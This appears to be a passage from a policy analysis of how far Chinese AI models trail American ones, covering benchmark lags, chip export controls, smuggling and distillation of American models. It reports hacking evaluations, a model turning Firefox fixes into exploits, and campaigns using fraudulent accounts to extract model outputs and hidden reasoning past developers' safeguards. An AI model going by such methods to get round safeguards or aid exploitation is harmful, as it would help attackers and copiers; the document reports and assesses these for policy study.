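The WeirdML team measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 such gaps. The gap is almost twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones.

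The most likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or adjust a model until it does well on them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap in everyday work is larger still, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Closed developers' servers also receive the ARC-AGI questions during testing, and outside companies that host open models sometimes run them incorrectly. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis are private, so the difference may partly reflect the type of task. Eight to ten months is therefore better treated as a high estimate for released models than as a correction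 to the public figure.

None of these estimates includes models that developers keep for internal use. Leading American companies hold back some of their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so the gap between the best models in each country could be larger than the gap between released ones. Chinese developers may hold models back too, which would offset some of this effect.

### Short lags can hide large differences in ability

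AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole company networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had greatly raised the frontier in April 2026.

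AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, the strongest open model at the time, together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results:

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress in exploiting 41 browser flaws | 76.2 per cent | 32.2 per cent | 24.4 per cent |
| Flaws exploited to take full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
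| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

A lag is roughly the follower's distance from the frontier divided by the speed at which the frontier moves. A model 8 points behind a frontier that advances 1 point a month is eight months behind. If both speed up to 2 points a month, the lag eventually falls to four months, though the gap is still 8 points. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that everyone is moving faster, but it still leaves defenders less time to prepare.

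Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking and AISI's July estimate used different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also warns that its scores for particular fields can't show long-term trends. A model that trails the leaders may be dangerous well before it catches up. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

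### From the data centre to one machine

The latest direct estimate for consumer machines is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year. This lag is longer than the lag for open-weight models in general, because the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips.

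Mozilla's September report has newer data but gives the gaps in points, not months. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. That GPU may be a data-centre chip rather than a consumer product. One model that Tom's Hardware gives as an example needs an Nvidia B300 with at least 180 gigabytes of memory. A criminal with a desktop computer is therefore further behind than the usual four-month figure suggests, unless they rent a larger machine or pay someone else to host the model.

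A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model an actor can run. A follower with a cheaper model can sometimes run more. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Why a lag cannot show whether controls work

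Researchers can measure the total lag but not how much of it controls caused, and part of any lag would exist without them. Controls might have added six months of a seven-month lag, or none of it. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that controls fail, since it might have been even shorter without them.

A growing lag doesn't prove that chip controls work either. The leaders might have invested more, or the followers might have chosen a poor design. A shortage of chips would lengthen the lag and distillation would shorten it, so the lag could stay the same even if both effects were large. The WeirdML team's trend could mean that the controls failed or that they worked after a delay, because the gap reached its minimum more than two years after the first major American chip controls of October 2022 and then grew. To choose between these readings, researchers need evidence about what Chinese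 developers lacked and what they would have done with it.

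## Chip controls as a test of denying China computing power

American restrictions on AI chips provide only indirect evidence of whether a rule for OpenAI or Anthropic would slow a Chinese programme, because the restrictions apply to chip suppliers. But they are the largest attempt so far to limit another state's AI through US rules. The US government has enforced some of them strictly and others hardly at all, and the results differ.

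### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first major controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. BIS says the controls aim to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to manufacture its own, and gives military advantage as the reason.

The 2022 rule covered powerful chips only if they also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia slowed this data exchange and sold China two slightly altered models, the A800 and H800. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, credits these chips with enabling the rise of DeepSeek. An update in October 2023 replaced the speed limit with a measure of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The update also extended licensing requirements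 to 43 countries, because sellers had been routing chips through intermediaries.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need (Covington, 2024). News of the plan had leaked in July, and according to Heim, Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory in the meantime to last several years.

The "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended chip controls to most of the world. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no limits, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Each country in between, including India, could import computing power equal to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. The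 rule also limited where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models, so it partly regulated developers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, so the rule provides no evidence on whether its import caps or storage limits would have worked.

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on direct sales. It now reviews licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* also describes a cap, which limits the exports to half the computing power that goes to American customers. The Institute for Progress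 (IFP), a think tank that advocates tighter controls, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could previously sell to China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that export law did not cover this kind of service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

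A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. That many chips would take about a month to train the 70-billion-parameter model in Koonin's example, and they are far too few for a frontier model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers intermediaries who train or supply models for Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly.

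The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate has not. BIS now says that its 2023 rules prohibited such renting all along, which contradicts how most companies and their lawyers had read them.

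### How large the American advantage is

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is concerned about AI risk, says in a popular account of the chip controls that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. These widely circulated figures measure different things, existing computing power and production, and both are less certain than they sound.

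The 50-fold figure comes from IFP. In congressional testimony in June 2026, David Feith gave IFP's underlying numbers for that year, which were 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip) and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The American figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's, which IFP rounds to 50–100. In December 2025, IFP had estimated a 21- to 49-fold advantage in chips made in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling. "American production" means chips that American companies design, including those that TSMC makes for them.

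The 16-fold figure is less well sourced. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) also attributes it to IFP, but as a ratio of compute used for training, which would put China about 13 months behind. IFP's own policy report puts the American advantage in available computing power at about tenfold, and cites forthcoming work as its source. The 16-fold figure is therefore best treated as an estimate for training, not for all computing power.

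Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives lower figures. It draws on customs records and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. The ratio is about seven to one. The estimate counts chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents does not count as Chinese.

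| Ratio, US to China | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 | Computing power located in each country, supplied since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| About 10 | Computing power that each country can use | IFP |
| 16 | Computing power for training | Heffernan, citing IFP |
| More than 25 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 43 to 111 | American output against Huawei's, 2026 | IFP, in Feith |

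Smuggling adds a good deal of uncertainty to estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If the estimate for compute that wasn't smuggled is right, the total could be as low as 1.6 million or as high as 2.9 million. An American advantage that is tenfold at the median could then range from sevenfold to twelvefold.

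### Where China's computing power comes from

Huawei's chips come mostly from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei's output. Epoch AI says memory is now the tighter constraint. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory. 80,000 Hours reports that about 16 per cent of this year's Huawei AI chips use Chinese memory. The others depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

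Some of Huawei's supply also came from Taiwan. Heim reports that TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip), equivalent to about 1 million H100s, for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. Heim wrote in 2025 that this was far more than all smuggling, which estimates then put at tens of thousands of chips. By Epoch AI's later figures, the amount smuggled was similar to the amount TSMC supplied.

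Chinese companies have kept buying American chips legally, first the altered Nvidia models and then the H20. 80,000 Hours reports that this year they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits. It expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Renting has given Chinese developers access to better chips than they could import. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. The White House has said that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calls these chips banned, while IFP treats such renting as legal at the time. Both descriptions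 have some basis, because the United States had banned the sale of these chips to China but did not settle the rules on renting them until November.

Estimates of smuggling rest partly on trade statistics that don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as two countries recording the same shipment differently when it passes through a third.

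### What happened where governments enforced the rules

The clearest result comes from Malaysia, which began to require permits for exporting chips when the United States threatened to restrict shipments to it. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent. As with South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1976, American pressure worked through another government that had something to lose.

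Those imports fell by 80 per cent, but China's supply may have fallen by less. Traders could move to other countries, as Carnegie had predicted in 2025 after new controls on the Middle East and Central Asia were followed by smuggling in Southeast Asia. The permits also applied only to chips that left Malaysia, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips there.

Washington has often chosen not to press harder. For a year after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some sellers were unsure whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences. BIS (2026) confirmed on 31 May that they did, but Quartz (2026) notes that nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries had received by then. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter, relays a report that President Trump approved tougher limits on suspected smuggling three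 times this year and that officials accused the Commerce Department of delaying them. Beijing can also retaliate, because American industry needs Chinese rare earths. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* gives this as a reason for Washington's caution.

In November 2026 there were signs that restrictions on rented chips were having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centres had idle capacity. The article suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

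These reports are suggestive but very early. Under the new rule, data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their deadline is in mid-February 2027. Any effect in November must have come from companies that acted in advance or from earlier pressure on particular data centres. American developers were making their models harder to copy at the same time, so a longer lag could not be credited to the chip rule alone.

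### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. According to a Brookings commentary, DeepSeek and Alibaba produced highly capable models despite the controls, and a ban on American chips leaves the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tight controls, accepts that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on models that need less compute because they could not match American hardware.

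China's response to the H200 suggests that export controls were not what drove its push for self-sufficiency. If they were, selling China good American chips should have weakened that push. Instead, Chinese customs at first blocked the chips, as TIME reported, and Beijing told AI companies to hold off buying them to protect domestic chipmakers. It later approved some imports, but NDTV reported in September that Beijing was still avoiding the chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a two-track policy in which officials have told Chinese chip factories to buy half their tools at home and AI companies to run finished models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research.

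The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term without changing Beijing's plans. The original controls may still have started or strengthened those plans, since a government that has lost a supply once may not trust it again. But the finding suggests that Washington can't now reverse them by selling more. IFP argues that the sales also hurt the United States, because H200s for China use scarce memory and factory capacity that would otherwise almost certainly go to chips for American customers.

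China's drive for self-sufficiency also doesn't mean it will achieve it. CFR made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, doubling the highest public estimate of its 2025 production, and still projected that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese output is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030, partly because Huawei lacks access to the most precise manufacturing.

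The controls seem to have worked best on chipmaking machines. By IFP's estimates, the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. IFP blames the difference on legal sales, smuggling, weak checks on foreign chip factories and rented computing power. The comparison is informative because it covers the same two countries over the same years, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, since China was already far behind in chipmaking before 2022 and has been unable to buy the most advanced Dutch machines since 2019.

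How much the controls slowed Chinese AI depends on what its developers would have bought without them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. It adds that those companies spent about four times less on AI chips than American ones in 2025. Together these figures imply a 6.4-fold gap (4 × 1.6), of which money explains the larger part. If the controls only raised prices, the lag formula puts their contribution at

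ln 1.6 / ln g

years, or between one and a half and two and a half months for values of g from 50 down to 10. IFP instead credits the controls with the entire tenfold advantage, which by the same formula would be worth 7 to 12 months.

The low estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have spent no more if they could have bought chips freely. Some evidence supports this. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies are short of capital as well as compute, and Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But some demand is unmet. Reuters found more than $3.2 billion of planned Chinese projects that call for restricted Nvidia chips, according to Banyan Hill, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. A company that can't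 serve customers earns less and has less to spend on chips. The controls were therefore probably worth more than two and a half months, but less than IFP's figure, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

Heim adds that a shortage of chips limits a whole industry more than any single model. A company can have enough chips for one excellent training run but too few to run experiments or serve millions of users. Most of that damage would not show up in a comparison of the best models.

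### Why a comparison before and after 2022 is not enough

The American share of newly supplied computing power rose from about 60 per cent a year in 2022–24 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch AI's data. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, and American companies began spending on data centres at a rate that Chinese ones could not match. That spending would have raised the American share even without the controls.

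The timing of any effect is also unclear. According to IFP, developers keep using chips to train frontier models for about four years, so China may still be training them on chips it bought in 2023. Stockpiled memory also delayed the effect of the 2024 rule. Washington changed the controls nearly every year and enforced them unevenly, so China was not cut off from American chips on any single date.

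The comparison also cannot show what Beijing would have done if Washington had never imposed chip controls. It might have subsidised Huawei anyway, or let Nvidia supply the market for another decade.

### What this implies for rules on AI developers

The controls worked best where China depended on very few sellers. The Dutch government could keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China by stopping one company, ASML, from selling them there. Chinese companies still got access to chips, which passed through many resellers and data centres. A rule that requires AI developers to screen their customers is closer to the chip controls, since a Chinese company can look for an intermediary or another supplier. The remote-access rule will test this kind of screening, because it requires chip suppliers to ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers.

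Kimi K3 also shows a gap in measures that bind only American developers. If the White House is right, Moonshot trained it partly on American chips in Thailand and then published the weights. A ban on American open-weight releases would not have prevented this, but a licence requirement for rented chips might have.

Slowing American developers might still slow Chinese ones, because they learn so much from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on American developers' compute would shrink the American lead, though probably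 not eliminate it. This argument depends on China remaining short of chips, because a Chinese developer with plenty of them could keep advancing while the Americans waited.

Because Commey adds the rates, the delay from developer measures depends on chip controls, and vice versa. With the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, closing routes worth 0.35 lengthened the average wait from about 13 months to 20. If the remaining 0.60 is all building, and chip controls first halve it to 0.30, closing the same routes lengthens the wait from 18 months to 40. In this example, developer measures add three times as much delay when the programme is short of chips.

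## Copying and theft: what developers can withhold from rivals

A Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips can still benefit from the computing an American company has paid for by distilling or stealing its models. There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers copy American models, though most of the figures come from American companies and officials. There is much less evidence of stolen weights.

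### What distillation transfers

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger "teacher" model, stores the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains a "student" model to reproduce the rest. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

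The sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. If the answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student learns to reason in a similar way.

Distillation saves compute because the student model learns from solutions the teacher model has already found. American developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning takes more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A student model can skip the failed attempts. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

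Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers less ability to a smaller model. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, with models of several sizes distilled from it. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.

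A developer that distills another company's model still needs chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. In its account, the large gains come later, when the student model does its own reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

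A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covert distillation does not reproduce the full performance of the original model. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. A distilled model can be worse than the original overall and still match it at one skill, particularly after further training. A gap in overall performance therefore gives little reassurance to a government trying to keep one dangerous ability from rivals.

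### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The numbers were much larger in September, when the company named seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

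| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic has a stake in these claims because it competes with the developers it accuses, has asked Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't easily check its numbers. In June, the company told a Senate committee that Alibaba used about 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, while the September report describes five times as many exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts. The two disclosures may cover different periods or campaigns.

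The totals also don't show how much training data anyone collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It says Alibaba also used Claude to build training systems and do AI research. Such use of paid access would help Alibaba get better at building models even if it never trained on Claude's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which examines the February claims, describes the likely impact of the three campaigns as "very mixed".

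Other sources give stronger evidence that the practice exists than of its scale. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. The agencies have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but their government is also a party to the dispute.

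Chinese researchers' own publications are harder to dismiss. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects are openly described and far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army and the defence industry also publish on distillation, so the practice isn't confined to commercial developers.

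### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department investigated whether Moonshot had also used American chips illegally. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions, according to The Standard.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers limited support for the specific charge. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and reports only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. In that case, according to Infobae's summary, Zhipu targeted Fable's hacking abilities but found the defences too difficult and turned to an older Opus model. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded also went to Opus. Officials may have evidence that Anthropic left out, or K3 may have been distilled mainly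 from Opus.

American officials were divided. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and accused leading American developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models. Analysts warned that sanctions could wreck the planned talks between the two governments, but the September summit went ahead.

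If the accusation is right, whatever K3 learned from Claude is now available to anyone, in China or elsewhere, with enough chips to run the model, because Moonshot published its weights. Preventing one company from copying could therefore also delay groups that never copied anything.

### The Chinese replies

At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique, said it was open to acting against real theft, and promised nothing specific. Beijing's policies encourage distillation to put cheap AI in factories, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where the limits are.

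According to a Fudan University memo (2026), Washington has the broader aim of keeping access to frontier AI, and competition around it, aligned with American interests. The law only partly supports Washington's case. Distillation is generally legal, and American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba dispute in June. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to train competing systems, so Toner (2026) describes the campaigns to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a breach of contract terms. Those terms are hard to enforce against a company with no American assets.

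ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has given up distilling rivals' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays two explanations: ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, thought that a company copying Claude can close the gap but will struggle to get ahead. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His admission is useful evidence because it goes against the company's interest, though one firm's experience can't show how far the whole industry would fall behind without distillation.

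### Does distillation close half the gap?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation closes about half the distance between American and Chinese models. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both relay the estimate. IFP starts from a 16-fold American advantage in compute, which it says should put China about 13 months behind. In the formula for the lag behind a moving frontier, those two numbers imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year:

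L = ln 16 / ln 13 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months

The observed lag is about 6.5 months, which at the same growth rate corresponds to an advantage of 13^(6.5/12), or about 4. Distillation would therefore shorten the lag by the other 6.5 months, as much as giving Chinese developers four times as many chips would.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs. With the observed lag kept at 6.5 months, IFP's tenfold figure for available computing power and growth rates of 10-fold or 50-fold a year give quite different answers:

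| Compute advantage | Growth a year | Expected lag | Months left to explain | Equivalent increase in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13× | 13.0 months | 6.5 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 13× | 10.8 months | 4.3 | 2.5-fold |
| 16 | 10× | 14.4 months | 7.9 | 4.6-fold |
| 16 | 50× | 8.5 months | 2.0 | 1.9-fold |
| 10 | 50× | 7.1 months | 0.6 | 1.2-fold |

Estimating distillation's effect by subtraction also counts everything else that helps a follower. ChinaTalk points out that a company a few months behind can buy older training data at a fraction of the price and use techniques that American developers have already shown to work. The same article estimates that the real lag is about two months longer than the public one because American companies hold back their best models, which would leave only 4.5 of the 13 months to explain.

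IFP used subtraction and also calibrated its estimate on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In those experiments, DeepSeek distilled its own model with full access to it, whereas a rival using covert accounts sees less. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate suggests an effect of similar size, though the evidence is thin. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, using methods that included distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

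People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason these models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* favours government action but notes that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes fails to improve the student model. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that this uncertainty is a reason to measure distillation's contribution before adding restrictions.

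Distillation seems to save China several months, and half the gap is a plausible central guess. Anthropic claims that closing chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the upper end of that range is harder to accept. IFP's inputs give a lead of about 12 months if distillation ended entirely, and a 24-month lead would need a 169-fold compute advantage at the same growth rate.

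### Hidden reasoning and shared warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use software to flag attempts to extract it, and suspend suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the new obstacles.

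A cut of that size may still leave enough data to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, and that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Removing 90 per cent of MiniMax's tokens would leave 10 billion, and removing 99 per cent would leave 1 billion. Keeping up with the frontier takes much more data than distilling R1 once, so the defences probably do set rivals back, but the loss in capability should be smaller than the loss in data.

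Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and usually the actions that produced it. A rival can test the code and train on whatever passes. ChinaTalk considers coding the area where Chinese developers have copied most, and coding is closely related to finding and exploiting flaws in other people's systems. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

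Detection works better if companies share what they find, because a group banned by one developer can become another's customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Defending against copying might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. A developer with thinner margins may decide to be less strict, and copiers need access to only one good model. They would still have alternatives if every developer cut them off. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write similar training data, and that they distil mainly because it is much cheaper.

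### Subsidiaries and resellers

A developer can refuse a Chinese company only if it knows who the customer is. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, discussed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and export law did not similarly restrict the subsidiaries' use of AI.

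The companies set different limits on who can use their models. Google allows service in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, where it believes it can enforce its rules. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. The US government has left these decisions to the companies, apart from a short-lived order in June on two Claude models.

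The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spread of spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use exports. Some states never joined and others barely enforced it, so sellers set up where the rules were weaker. After export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, for example, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Council recommends checking the whole chain of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, following key individuals from one company to the next, and getting allies to adopt the same rules.

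The comparison is useful on ownership but leaves out an advantage that AI developers have. Spyware makers wanted to sell and moved to escape the controls, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic remain within reach of American law, want to keep distillers out, and can monitor how customers use the model after the sale. They are weaker on resale. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market in access to Claude, where some resellers also sell their users' questions and answers as training data. So a developer may correctly verify its direct customer and still supply a distiller.

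### RAND's five security levels

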